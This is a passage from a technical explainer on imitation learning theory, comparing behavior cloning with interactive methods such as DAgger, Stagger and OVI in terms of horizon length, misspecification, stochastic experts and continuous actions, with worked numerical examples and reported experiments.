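which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. Known results on maximum likelihood give D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. And because a deterministic expert never produces a trajectory that contains a disagreement, each such trajectory adds its full probability under the learner to the sum. So ρ is at most D², and the theorem follows (with somewhat larger constants in the published version).

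Rajaraman and colleagues had already found the same dependence on the horizon for linear policies, using a specialized algorithm. The newer proof covers any class of policies that contains the expert's and applies to the training method engineers already use.

### Where the factor of H went

The quadratic argument also counts the full episode as lost after the first mistake, but it estimates the probability of that mistake differently. It first bounds the error rate per step, ε, by about log|Π|/n, and then multiplies by H because the first mistake could occur at any of H steps. Foster and colleagues point out that neither estimate can be improved on its own. But no task reaches the worst case of both at once if the same policy class serves all steps.

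With 10,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each, one point per step, and a policy class with log(|Π|/δ) = 20, the older analysis allows an error rate of 20/10,000 = 0.002 per step. Multiplying by H² = 1,000,000 gives a bound of 2,000 points on the loss, twice the maximum score for an episode. Under the newer analysis, at most 0.2% of episodes contain any mistake, so the loss is at most about 2 points.

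If mistakes are spread evenly over the steps, a 0.2% chance of any mistake in 1,000 steps means an error rate of about 0.000002 per step. The per-step error has shrunk by a factor of H. This is possible because the recordings contain ten million labeled steps, all of which are evidence about the same rule.

In some tasks, the extra steps carry no extra information. Suppose the car stays in one state for the whole episode, so that each recording repeats one label 1,000 times. The error rate per step may then really be 0.002. But all the mistakes are now in the same 0.2% of episodes, which can lose at most 1,000 points each, so the loss is again 2 points.

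Neither case applies if the policy has separate parameters for each step. Each of the 1,000 rules then learns from only 10,000 labels, and choosing all of them requires log|Π| to be H times as large as for a single rule. Put into the theorem, this brings back the square:

| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R · log\|Π\| / n | R · H · log\|Π₁\| / n |
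| One point per step (R = H) | H · log\|Π\| / n | H² · log\|Π₁\| / n |

Here Π₁ is the class of rules available at a single step. In the earlier tabular example, behavior cloning could lose 10 points. If the expert uses the same rule at every step and the learner knows this, the rate falls from SH²/N to SH/N, which reduces the possible loss to 0.1 points.

A policy that shares parameters across steps can still behave differently at different times. A language model's transformer applies the same weights to every token, but its input gets longer and its behavior changes as it generates text. Foster and colleagues consider parameter sharing the important case because, they write, virtually all practical work on imitation learning uses it.

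### A limit that queries cannot beat

An upper bound for cloning does not rule out that an interactive learner could do better, so Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For every n and H, there is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which any learner loses on the order of H/n points on average. This holds even if the learner can query the expert throughout n episodes and knows exactly how the environment works. The task has μ = 1, so mistakes are as easy to recover from as one could reasonably ask.

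In one such task, a car starts on a common road, or with probability 1/n on a rare one, and stays on that road whatever it does. Each correct action earns one point, up to H per episode. The two candidate policies take the same actions on the common road but opposite actions on the rare one. In n episodes, the chance of never seeing the rare road is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37% for large n. A learner that hasn't seen it can only guess, and a wrong guess loses all H points on the rare road. The expected loss is about 0.37 × ½ × H/n, or 0.18 H/n. Queries don't help because the learner can't steer onto the rare road to ask about it.

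This is a worst-case result. It means that no interactive method improves on cloning for every policy class, but one may still do much better in a particular task. Foster and colleagues construct several such tasks. They also became more careful about their conclusion. In the abstract of their first version, they called the gap between offline and online imitation "not fundamental". In the conference version, they call it "smaller than previously thought" and warn that the theorem may not account for misspecification or geometric structure.

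Queries do help when each step has separate parameters, as in the recoverable tabular case. For a version of DAgger with the log loss, Foster and colleagues prove a loss on the order of μ · log|Π|/n (up to a logarithm), compared with R · log|Π|/n for cloning. With shared parameters, their bound for the same algorithm is μH · log|Π|/n. If each step is worth one point, this improves on cloning's bound only when μ is below 1, meaning that a wrong action loses less than a single step's reward.

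The apparent disadvantage of querying the expert came from the algorithm and its analysis. Li and Zhang later designed Tragger, a variant of DAgger that labels whole trajectories and matches cloning's guarantee up to constants, without assuming recoverability. So if the budget counts trajectories and the policy shares its parameters, the best known general guarantees for interactive learning and cloning are the same. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) likewise describes log-loss cloning as optimal even among interactive algorithms when the total cost is bounded and the policy shares parameters.

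### Experts who choose at random

So far the expert has been deterministic, so a single recorded action could rule out a policy. If the expert sometimes goes left and sometimes right in the same state, a single action gives little evidence about its policy. The learner has to estimate how often the expert takes each action, and the error of that estimate shrinks only as 1/√n.

Suppose a driver chooses between two roads at the start of each episode, taking each about half the time. One road is worth 1,000 points and the other nothing. After 10,000 recordings, the learner's estimate of this frequency is typically off by half a percentage point, which changes its average score by 5 points. Reducing that difference to half a point takes a million recordings. The error may raise the score, but the learner can't tell which road is better without seeing rewards. Asking the driver again only gives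 it another random choice.

Foster and colleagues express the loss through a variance σ², which measures how much the expert's own random choices change the expected total reward. Up to logarithmic factors, it is on the order of

√(σ² · log|Π| / n) + R · log|Π| / n.

For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero and only the second term remains. In general σ can be as large as R, so if each step earns up to one point, reaching a fixed loss in points can take a number of recordings proportional to H². The same limit applies to interactive learners. For any σ² between H and H², there is a task in which they lose on the order of √(σ²/n) with probability at least 1/8. When no action is more than a few points better or worse than the expert's average choice, σ² grows only in proportion to H.

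This version of the theorem is the relevant one for language models, because people can continue a text in many ways. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, then R = 1 and the length of the answer has no direct effect on the bound. Some researchers have speculated that training on next-token prediction makes errors accumulate in long texts. Foster and colleagues expect that these errors instead come from failing to learn the distribution well, because of the architecture, data or optimization. Their theorem is consistent with this but can't confirm it, since it takes the quality of the learned distribution as given.

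### Tests with longer and longer episodes

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained imitators on tasks whose length they could change. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert earned about 1 point at every length. Each imitator had the same network architecture as its expert but started from fresh random weights, so realizability held by design.

In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure controls its joints to walk to the right. The expert was a small network trained by reinforcement learning. Episodes ranged from 50 to 500 steps, and the number of recordings went up to 500. The imitator's loss was largely the same at every length. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game where the network's input is color images, episodes ranged from 50 to 300 steps, and the loss fell slightly as they got longer. Foster and colleagues suspect the loss fell because longer recordings contain more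 labeled states.

The third task was closer to text. A small GPT-2 model received a string of round, square and curly brackets and had to close the open ones in the right order, using exactly H more symbols. Computer scientists call the set of correctly nested strings a Dyck language. The model learned from up to 10,000 examples and scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. On this task, the loss clearly rose as H went from 10 to 40.

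Foster and colleagues argue that this does not contradict the theorem, because longer strings are harder to complete and require a more complex expert, which means a larger log|Π|. As evidence, they show that the size of the expert network's weights also grew with H. In a simple driving game, both the weights and the loss grew much less. The explanation is plausible, but the size of the weights is only a rough indicator of complexity, and almost any increase in loss could be attributed to a harder task. The bracket experiment mainly shows that a theorem without H in it doesn't guarantee that long tasks are as easy as short ones.

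The experiments also give little reason to credit the log loss in particular. Imitators trained with squared error did about as well in Walker2d and the driving game, though in BeamRider training with squared error failed, probably for numerical reasons. In Walker2d, however, the log loss on held-out recordings was a good guide to how well the imitator would walk, whereas imitators with nearly the same squared error sometimes earned quite different rewards. The tests show that cloning can cope with long episodes, but none included an interactive learner, so they don't show whether queries would have helped.

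Foster and colleagues see no conflict between their results and the many experiments in which DAgger beat cloning. Those experiments mostly used other losses, such as the hinge loss or squared error, and didn't test whether the choice of loss mattered.

### Paying by the label

The lower bound counts expert labels by the episode, so 1,000 labeled states in one episode count as a single unit. Li and Zhang object that the learner can request fewer labels at a time. On the rare road in the example above, one label gives the learner all the information, and the other 999 repeat it.

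Their algorithm, Stagger (short for state-wise DAgger), asks one question per rollout:

1. Roll out the current policy.
2. Pick one state at random from the rollout and ask the expert what to do there.
3. Give more weight to the candidate policies that agree with the answer, and let the weighted mixture drive next.

After N rounds it picks one of the N mixtures at random. The analysis is short. The expert's policy is among the candidates and predicts every answer with certainty, so its log loss is zero. The weighting scheme then keeps the learner's total log loss over all N rounds below log|Π|, however many rounds there are. The learner's average error rate in its own states is therefore about log|Π|/N. With H steps per episode and a cost of at most μ per mistake, the loss is on the order of

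μH · log|Π| / N.

In this formula, N is the number of individual answers, not trajectories. Ordinary DAgger collects H answers before it updates the policy, so it asks most of its questions using a policy that the first few answers could already have improved. Li and Zhang estimate that this delay can multiply the number of labels needed by H.

For the comparison with cloning, let C again be the cost of one answer in recorded states. The price of N answers would buy CN/H recorded trajectories, for which the bound on cloning is on the order of RH · log|Π|/(CN). Setting the two bounds equal gives a break-even price of

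C = R/μ.

Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps worth one point each, so R = H = 1,000, and a mistake loses at most 10 points if the expert then takes over. Ignoring constants, Stagger needs 20,000 expert answers to get within 10 points of the expert when log|Π| = 20, while cloning needs 2,000 trajectories, or 2 million recorded states. The break-even price of an answer is therefore 100 times the price of a recorded state.

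| Cost of one answer (C) | Labor for Stagger | Labor for cloning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 100 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 200 | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

If one mistake can ruin the whole episode, μ = R and the break-even value of C is 1. Since C is at least 1, Stagger then has no advantage.

The factor of 100 compares two worst-case guarantees, and cloning may do much better than its guarantee in a given task. The difference is real in the rare-road task, where cloning needs on the order of H² recorded states to reach a fixed loss and Stagger needs only on the order of H answers. But an offline learner could save just as much by recording only the first step of each episode, so Stagger's advantage in that task comes from collecting expert labels one at a time instead of a whole episode at a time, and does not depend on asking about states the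 learner visits.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of rollouts, as Li and Zhang acknowledge. In the example, Stagger runs 20,000 episodes, or up to 20 million steps, to collect its 20,000 labels. That's no problem in a simulator, but running that many episodes on a physical robot would probably cost far more than the labels.

It is also unclear whether every expert label should count the same. Zhang's lecture slides on this work, *Understanding the utility of interaction in imitation learning*, list more realistic cost models as an open problem, because an expert can label ten consecutive states much more easily than ten unrelated ones. Stagger queries the expert only on unrelated states.

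### What Stagger saved in practice

Li and Zhang compared the two methods on four simulated robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D) with episodes of 1,000 steps. The experts were trained neural networks, so getting answers from them took no extra effort. Keeping a weight for every possible network is impractical, so instead of step 3 the program trained one network to have low log loss on all the answers collected so far.

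Over ten runs per task, Stagger often needed only half as many labels as behavior cloning to do as well. The savings were smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. For Walker2D, Li and Zhang suggest that Stagger would still be worthwhile at C = 3. These savings are useful but far smaller than a factor of 100. If a human expert needed four times as long to answer a question as to demonstrate one step, demonstrations would probably have been the better choice on all four tasks.

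Part of the saving may also come from labeling more varied states. Cloning received labels for consecutive states in the recordings, while each of Stagger's labels came from a different rollout. In a follow-up test with 400 labels for Hopper and Ant, cloning would have seen less than half of one full episode. Comparing Stagger with cloning on 400 states picked at random from many recordings would show more clearly how much it helps to label the learner's own states.

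### Recordings first, questions later

Most projects start with some recordings, and an untrained learner queries the expert poorly. If it crashes in the first few seconds of every rollout, it can't query the expert about any later state. Warm-Stagger, also by Li and Zhang, first discards every policy that contradicts a recorded action, then runs Stagger on the remaining policies.

They designed a task in which this combination does far better than either part. The expert usually walks along a ledge, where any wrong step is fatal. Now and then it ends up on a safe slope and climbs straight back. A learner that makes a mistake on the slope slides into a rest area with only one way out, which, like the ladder in the pit, the recordings don't show. Cloning therefore has to learn almost every state on the slope to avoid sliding down. Stagger on its own keeps falling off the ledge and explores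 very little. Warm-Stagger learns the ledge from recordings, slides into the rest area and asks the expert one question there.

With S states, cloning and Stagger can each use on the order of HS labels and still do badly, while Warm-Stagger matches the expert with roughly S recorded states and a few answers. In a simulation with 200 ledge states, 1,000 slope states and 100 steps, cloning still did poorly after seeing 80% of the slope. Warm-Stagger did much better than both alternatives when it started from 800 recorded states, but with only 200 it first had to finish learning the ledge.

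The general guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. Warm-Stagger's bound is the smaller of two terms, one for the recordings and one for the answers, but the recordings term can be up to H times worse than the bound for cloning alone. Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove the factor of H.

On the four robots, Warm-Stagger received an eighth, a quarter or half of its budget as recordings. At C = 1, it did about as well as Stagger, and better on Ant. At C = 2, the best split did better than both cloning and Stagger according to the paper, though Zhang says only that this "sometimes" happened. The best split was known only afterwards, so a team with a single budget would have to guess it.

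### What the proofs assume

The case for cloning depends on several premises, and most of them apply to Stagger's guarantee as well.

- Realizability: if even the best policy in the class makes occasional mistakes, the factor of H can come back, as Foster and colleagues show for cloning that simply counts mistakes.
- A shared policy: one set of parameters has to serve all steps, and log|Π| must not grow much with the length of the task. The bracket experiment probably violates the second condition.
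- Discrete actions: a learner can match "left" exactly but not a steering angle of 3.7164… degrees. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that neither the log loss nor counting mistakes works for imitating a deterministic expert whose actions are continuous. The robot tasks above all have continuous actions, so they test the ideas outside the conditions of the theorems.
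- Exact optimization: training has to find the policy with the lowest loss. If it stops at a log loss of e above the minimum per trajectory, the bound on cloning grows by about R · e. Foster and colleagues stress that this has no factor of H, but e is a sum over the whole episode. An excess of just 0.001 per step adds up to 1 over 1,000 steps, and the guarantee is then worthless.
- Clean labels: the recorded actions have to be the ones the learner should copy. In Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, where one of the original authors returns to the question, random errors replace a fraction η of the expert's actions, and the learner has to match the expert without the errors. In the worst case, the number of recordings it needs then grows as (1 − η)^(−H). With 5% errors, that is a factor of about 170 for 100 steps and 28,500 for 200, whereas a learner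 that can query the same unreliable expert needs a number of rounds that grows only polynomially in H.

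## Learners that cannot copy the expert exactly

The best guarantee for behavior cloning assumes that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. In practice it often doesn't, a problem researchers call misspecification. For example, engineers train small networks to imitate much larger ones, and a humanoid robot has different joints from the person whose movements it copies. More recordings can't remove the resulting error, because even the best policy in the class makes some mistakes. But the learner may be able to find out through interaction which mistakes do little harm to its performance.

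### A hard first step and an easy second one

A learner may need an enormous policy class to be able to copy the expert. Foster and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the expert picks its first action at random according to a very complicated rule. For any N, they can make log|Π| on the order of N for a class that contains all the possible rules. An offline learner then needs on the order of N recordings to do reasonably well, while DAgger matches the expert's return after a few episodes, however large N is.

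DAgger succeeds because a wrong first action is easy to correct at the second step. It takes a first action without trying to predict the expert's, then queries the expert in the state that follows. An offline learner has no examples of the correction, so it has to get the first action right. Errors can hardly compound over two steps, so the advantage comes from what each learner has to represent, not from the horizon. Foster and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived", and their proof covers only offline learners that must choose a policy from the given class.

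They found a similar advantage for AggreVaTe, an interactive algorithm by Ross and Bagnell in which the expert also reveals Q_h(s, a), the value of each action if the expert takes over afterwards. Earlier proofs had shown only that AggreVaTe is no worse than DAgger. In another family of two-step tasks, AggreVaTe needs only a few episodes, while learners that ask only for the expert's actions need on the order of N. Offline learners also need that many, even if every recorded state is labelled with the value of every action, because the labels don't cover the states that the learner reaches by acting differently.

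A third example has only two candidate policies, so the learner can easily represent either one. Foster and colleagues take the earlier task with a common road and a rare one, and add a state that the expert never visits but where a single observation reveals which candidate is the expert's policy. A learner that deliberately goes there soon matches the expert. Offline learners still lose on the order of H/n points, and so does DAgger, because neither candidate policy would lead it to that state.

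### What misspecification does to next-token prediction

In these examples, the learner's class still contains the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop that assumption. They again measure error by the squared Hellinger distance D² over whole trajectories, and compare the trained policy with the best one in the class:

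D²(π̂, π_E) ≤ C · min_{π∈Π} D²(π, π_E) + (an error that vanishes with more data).

If C is 1, training finds a policy as close to the expert as the class allows. With the log loss, C can grow in proportion to H, even with unlimited data. This error amplification disappears when the class contains the expert's policy.

Suppose a language model writes 1,000-token answers, each scored from 0 to 1, and the best model in the class has D² = 0.0001. The expected loss in points is at most D, so this model loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training with the log loss could instead produce a model with D² of about 0.1, ignoring constants, which raises the bound to about 0.32 points.

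The log loss can also fail much more badly, because it has no upper limit. For example, a model might match the expert except that it can't produce one rare symbol, which appears in one of every 10,000 answers. The first recorded answer with that symbol gives the model an infinite loss. Training will then select a mediocre model that can produce every symbol, and C has no finite bound. Foster and colleagues proved a guarantee without a factor of H for misspecified classes, but it relies on a stricter measure of distance, the χ² divergence, which is infinite in cases like this.

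If the expert's own probabilities are available, as they often are when one model teaches another, developers can mix a little of them into the student's probabilities during training. The student then gives an action zero probability only if the expert does too. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this keeps C finite, but C is still roughly proportional to H.

The recordings themselves contain enough information to do better. A method called the ρ-estimator compares each candidate policy π with every rival π′. For each recorded trajectory, it takes the ratio x of the trajectory's probability under π to its probability under π′, and computes

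τ(x) = (1 − √x) / (1 + √x).

This penalty always lies between −1 and 1, so one impossible trajectory can't rule out an otherwise excellent candidate. The method compares each candidate with the competing policy that makes its total penalty largest, then picks the candidate for which that total is smallest. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, even without interaction, C then stays below a constant however long the trajectories are. But searching for the policy and its competitor at the same time is impractical for large networks.

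They also studied how much of this improvement an efficient algorithm could achieve for a simple language model with fixed features and adjustable weights. Assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can make C grow more slowly than every power of H. This does not rule out a factor such as √H. With an alphabet of two symbols, learning blocks of K symbols at a time can reduce C to about H/K, but the computation required rises steeply with K. For sequences of 1,000 symbols, blocks of 10 would reduce C from about 1,000 to about 100. Extra computation can therefore provide some of the benefit that people usually expect from interaction.

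Interaction may not remove the factor of H either. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C must grow with H for any method that fixes the policy one step at a time, including forward training, which queries the expert. The result is little evidence of practical losses, though, because in their example the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only 2^(−H). For 20 steps that is about one in a million, and multiplying it by 20 still leaves almost no error. They leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid the factor.

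Some evidence suggests that misspecification matters more than length in language models. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained base models with rewards to produce experts, then fine-tuned the same base models on the experts' answers. On three mathematical tasks, the fine-tuned models matched their experts. On the two tasks where the team also used solutions from another source, fine-tuning fell well short. They also argue that distances between distributions are too pessimistic a measure, since a student can score well while writing quite differently from its teacher.

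### Practicing where the expert has been

A learner judged by reward can make harmless mistakes freely, but it has to know which ones are harmless. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, let the learner find out through practice, without asking the expert anything new. Their algorithm, GUITAR, builds on the version of inverse reinforcement learning that starts practice episodes in the middle of a demonstration. It repeats two steps:

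1. Choose a reward function that separates the expert's behavior from the learner's past behavior.
2. Put the learner in recorded expert states and train it to earn that reward, starting with the last step of the task and working backward.

The original guarantee for such restarts assumed that the learner could copy the expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues replace this with a condition that they call reward-agnostic policy completeness. Take any policy π from the learner's class and any candidate reward function r. Let A(s, a) be the gain from taking action a once in state s before going back to π. The completeness error is

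ε_Π = max_{π,r} [ E_s max_a A(s, a) − max_{π′∈Π} E_s E_{a∼π′} A(s, a) ],

where s is a state that the expert visits. The first term is the average gain if the learner could choose the best action separately in every state. The second is the best average gain that a single policy in its class can achieve. If a robot hand can't grip a cup as a person does but has another grip that works nearly as well, ε_Π can be small even though the robot never copies the person's action.

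With unlimited demonstrations and enough practice, GUITAR loses at most about H · ε_Π points. This bound is linear in H if ε_Π stays bounded as tasks get longer, but ε_Π can be as large as H, which makes the bound quadratic. ε_Π is also hard to measure because it is a maximum over all policies and reward functions in two large classes.

Some such condition is unavoidable. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a family of tasks in which the expert lies outside the learner's class but will report the value of any action on request. Even with this help, a learner may need about as many queries, to the expert or to a simulator, as there are policies in its class to get within 0.25 of the optimum. That number can be as large as 2^H for a task of H steps, or about a million billion for 50 steps.

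The difficulty in their analysis is the amount of practice and computation required, not the number of demonstrations. If the learner knows exactly how the environment works, another of their algorithms, STILE, needs only a moderate number of demonstrations and no condition on ε_Π. But it compares every pair of policies in a tournament, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million policies, and a neural network class contains far more policies than that.

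The expert's states may also be the wrong ones to practice from. A humanoid robot might finish a backflip if started halfway through but never reach that point on its own. Training it there is wasted effort and may worsen its behavior in states it can reach. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore suggest restarting the learner from states in other recordings, such as mediocre demonstrations by a robot with the same body. Whether this helps depends on how well those recordings cover the states that the learner's best achievable policy would visit.

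One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where a barrier blocked the expert's route for the learner but not for the expert. The learner did better when it restarted from states it could reach than from the expert's states. If the learner can't copy the expert, a worse demonstrator with the learner's own limitations may provide more useful starting points.

### Learning what actions are worth

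An expert's policy contains details that don't affect the reward. If two roads home are equally fast, a driver may choose between them based on the weather or out of habit, and a learner that copies the driver has to predict those choices. A learner that knows both roads are equally good can take either.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner can do if it can represent the expert's value function but not the expert's policy. They assume value realizability, meaning that the learner has a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that contains the expert's true Q_h.

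Representing the expert's value function can be far less demanding than representing its policy. In one construction, the learner sees n bits and has three buttons. The expert presses button 0 or button 1, depending on a complicated function of the bits. Both are equally good, and button 2 is bad. A value function only has to separate button 2 from the other two, so the same class with two adjustable numbers works for every possible expert. A policy class that contains all those experts needs at least 2^n − n − 1 bits to specify one of its members, which is more than a million bits for n = 20. The construction exaggerates the practical difficulty, though, because a learner that always chose button 0 would do as well as the expert.

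If the expert always acts optimally, learning values instead of a policy never requires a larger class. Viano and colleagues turn any policy class that contains the expert into a value class that is no larger by giving the top value to every action a policy might take and zero to the rest. These values may be wrong, but their algorithm still works with them. The method can fail when the expert is imperfect. Suppose the expert takes the better of two actions 90% of the time, and the better one earns one point more. Both actions get the top value because the expert sometimes takes each, so the learner picks them equally often and earns 0.4 points less per step than the expert.

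### How OVI works

The algorithm, OVI (short for on-policy value-based imitation), learns about values by asking only for the expert's actions. AggreVaTe, by contrast, needs an expert that can report the values themselves. Like forward training, OVI trains a separate policy for each step of the task. For step h, it does the following:

1. Run the finished policies for steps 1 to h − 1 many times, and ask the expert what to do in each state they lead to.
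2. Start with a policy that takes every action equally often.
3. Find the value function in 𝒬 that most favors the expert's answers over the current policy's actions.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by e^(ηQ(s, a)), where Q is that function and η is a step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a total of K times, and use the average of the K policies for step h.

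In the three-button example, the buttons are worth 1, 1 and 0. The expert presses button 0 and gets 1, while a learner that picks at random gets 2/3 on average, a gap of about 0.33. With η = 1, one update changes the learner's probabilities to about 42%, 42% and 16%, and the gap shrinks to 0.16. After another update it is about 0.06. The learner still presses button 1 nearly half the time, which the expert didn't do, but this doesn't widen the gap because buttons 0 and 1 are worth the same.

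By the performance difference lemma, the learner's total loss is the sum of these gaps in the states it visits. The true function in 𝒬 is unknown, but if no function in 𝒬 shows a large gap, the true one doesn't either. Training one step at a time keeps the expert's answers relevant, because the states at step h depend only on policies OVI has already finished.

To get within ε points of the expert, OVI needs a number of expert answers on the order of

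H⁵ · R⁴ · log A · log|𝒬| / ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions and R is the largest possible total reward. The size of the policy class doesn't appear in the formula. This benefit of interaction is separate from recoverability.

### Why recordings are not enough

Viano and colleagues then prove that offline learners can't get the same benefit from value realizability alone. Their tasks have two steps and can be pictured as a building with X entrances. Each entrance has two doors, one to a familiar room and one to an unfamiliar room, and which door is which varies by entrance. In either room, pressing the right button earns one point. The expert always goes to the familiar room but would also know the right button in the unfamiliar one, so both doors are worth a full point. The learner has two candidate value functions, which disagree only about the button in the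 unfamiliar room.

The recordings never show the unfamiliar room, so an offline learner has to learn which door the expert takes at each entrance. If most entrances are rare, even a large set of recordings will miss many of them. At those entrances, the learner may go through the wrong door and then press the wrong button. To keep its expected loss below ε, it needs on the order of X/ε recordings, where X is the number of entrances. With 1,000 entrances and a target of 0.01 points, that is around 100,000 recordings, ignoring constants. An interactive learner can instead enter the unfamiliar room and ask the expert once which button to press.

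The bound applies to every offline algorithm, and the number of entrances matters even though there are only two candidate value functions. Offline methods that derive their policies only from those values can do even worse. With a single entrance, they use both doors equally often because both have the same value, and they may press the wrong button in the unfamiliar room. Viano and colleagues prove that these methods can lose at least a quarter of a point in such a task, however many recordings they have. Behavior cloning would solve the task after one recording by always taking the expert's door.

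Recorded demonstrations can be enough if they cover the states that the learner will reach. Viano and colleagues prove this for SPOIL, an earlier offline value-based method, when the expert is optimal. They don't expect recordings to have this coverage often in practice.

Knowing the reward function is not enough, because it gives no information about where each door leads. In another two-step family, a learner that knows the reward function exactly and can query the expert still needs on the order of X/ε rounds of interaction. A value function is more useful because it combines the reward with the consequences of each action.

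The next table lists which assumptions allow a learner to succeed in every task that satisfies them. A learner succeeds if the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon, the desired accuracy and the logarithm of the size of the class.

| What the learner's class contains | Recordings only | Expert queries |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes, with OVI |
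| The expert's policy | Yes, with behavior cloning | Yes, with DAgger |

The top row covers tasks with more than one step and unknown dynamics. Text generation has known dynamics, so the negative result for rewards doesn't apply to a language model that only writes text. The obstacle there is computation, because a known method that uses only a reward function has to search over complete responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible 100-token responses. OVI would search one token at a time, but it needs a function class that can represent the value of unfinished responses. Viano and colleagues haven't tested it on language models.

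### Shrinking the learner's network

They did test it on four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum). The expert in each task was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, trained by reinforcement learning. The learners also had two hidden layers, but with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons in each. A narrower network should be less able to reproduce the expert's actions.

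The experiment compared OVI with behavior cloning, DAgger and SPOIL, one method for each combination of data source (recordings or expert queries) and what the learner models (policies or values). The offline methods received 10 expert trajectories, and the interactive ones received expert labels on 10 of their own trajectories. Viano and colleagues repeated every run with 50 random seeds.

Cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks at the full width of 64, but both got worse as the network shrank. OVI had the best average return at every width and still did well with 2 neurons per layer. SPOIL generally declined faster than OVI. SPOIL's theory requires 𝒬 to contain the value functions of all the policies it produces, which a small network may not be able to represent.

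Results vary more by task than the overall result suggests. In CartPole and Acrobot, the two value-based methods beat the two that copy actions, and OVI clearly beat SPOIL only with the smallest networks. In LunarLander and Pendulum, the two interactive methods did best. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning values in the first two tasks and from asking the expert about the learner's own states in the other two.

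The tested program also differs from the one in the theorem. It used a single policy for all steps instead of a separate one for each, and it worked better when its training data included expert trajectories as well as its own. Viano and colleagues chose each method's settings using the full-width network and kept them for the smaller networks. DAgger and cloning may therefore have declined partly because the settings no longer suited the network.

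### What the theorem costs

For episodes with 100 steps and a total reward of at most 1, OVI's guarantee requires on the order of 10¹⁴ expert answers, before logarithmic factors, to get within 0.1 points of the expert. If the policy class contains a deterministic expert, behavior cloning needs about 10 · log|Π| trajectories, or 1,000 · log|Π| recorded actions. OVI then has the better guarantee only if log|Π| is around 100 billion times larger than log|𝒬|. If the class doesn't contain the expert, cloning loses its guarantee and the comparison no longer applies.

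Viano and colleagues offer two improvements. OVI+ reuses the expert's answers and needs only on the order of H³R² · log|𝒬| / ε² of them, or 10⁸ in the same example, but it needs about as many rollouts as before. Q-OVI needs fewer answers and fewer rollouts, but it has to keep a weight for every point on a fine grid of value functions, which is impossible for a neural network. They don't know whether an efficient algorithm could combine these advantages, or whether the steep dependence on H is unavoidable.

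The lower bounds also describe worst cases. They show that value realizability alone doesn't guarantee that an offline learner will do well. But many real tasks have more structure than a building whose doors follow no pattern. If nearby entrances used the same door, a network could learn the pattern from far fewer recordings.

OVI also doesn't contradict the result that a learner may need as many as 2^H queries even when the expert reports its values, because OVI depends on the learner having a small class that contains the expert's value function, which that result doesn't assume. Viano and colleagues leave open what happens when no candidate value function is exactly right. This is probably the case for their own smallest networks, since two neurons per layer are unlikely to represent the expert's values exactly, so the theorem may not explain why OVI did well with those networks.

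## Continuous actions and unstable systems

A learner can rarely match the expert exactly when actions are real numbers, such as steering angles, even if its policy class contains the expert's policy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which the expert's action depends on one number between 0 and 1 and never changes abruptly. With n examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action, but in the worst case it matches that action exactly in almost no states.

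This undermines the proof that behavior cloning copes with long horizons, because the learner and the expert now disagree in every episode. The probability ρ of at least one disagreement is 1, so the bound R · ρ guarantees only that the learner loses at most R, which is true of any policy. A useful guarantee has to account for how far apart the two actions are and how a small difference between them affects later states.

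### Keeping one number at zero

Suppose the state is a single number x, such as a car's distance from the middle of its lane, and it changes according to

x′ = 1.5x + u,

where u is the action. Without any action, a deviation grows by half at every step. The expert plays u = −1.5x, which brings x back to zero in one step from anywhere.

If every demonstration starts at x = 0 and nothing disturbs it, the recordings contain only x = 0 and u = 0. A learner that always outputs u = 0 fits them perfectly. Under this learner, a disturbance of 0.001 grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and reaches about 3.3 after 20 steps. More recordings of this kind don't help, because every rule of the form u = kx fits them equally well.

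One expert query at x = 1 returns −1.5. If the learner knows that the rule is linear, this answer determines k, and therefore the expert's action in every state. The answer doesn't have to be precise, since any k between −2.5 and −0.5 makes deviations shrink. If the learner couldn't assume that the rule is linear, it would need more answers.

But the learner only needs an example away from zero, and it doesn't have to reach that state itself. A single demonstration starting at x = 0.1 would have been just as informative.

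### Why stable systems can go wrong too

In the example, the system itself magnifies every deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning isn't safe even when deviations die out by themselves. They call a system stable if the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, and they require this both when the expert is in control and when nobody is.

Even so, there are tasks in which a learner can predict the expert's actions on recordings with an average error of ε, but its loss when it acts is on the order of

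min( 1.05^H · ε, c ),

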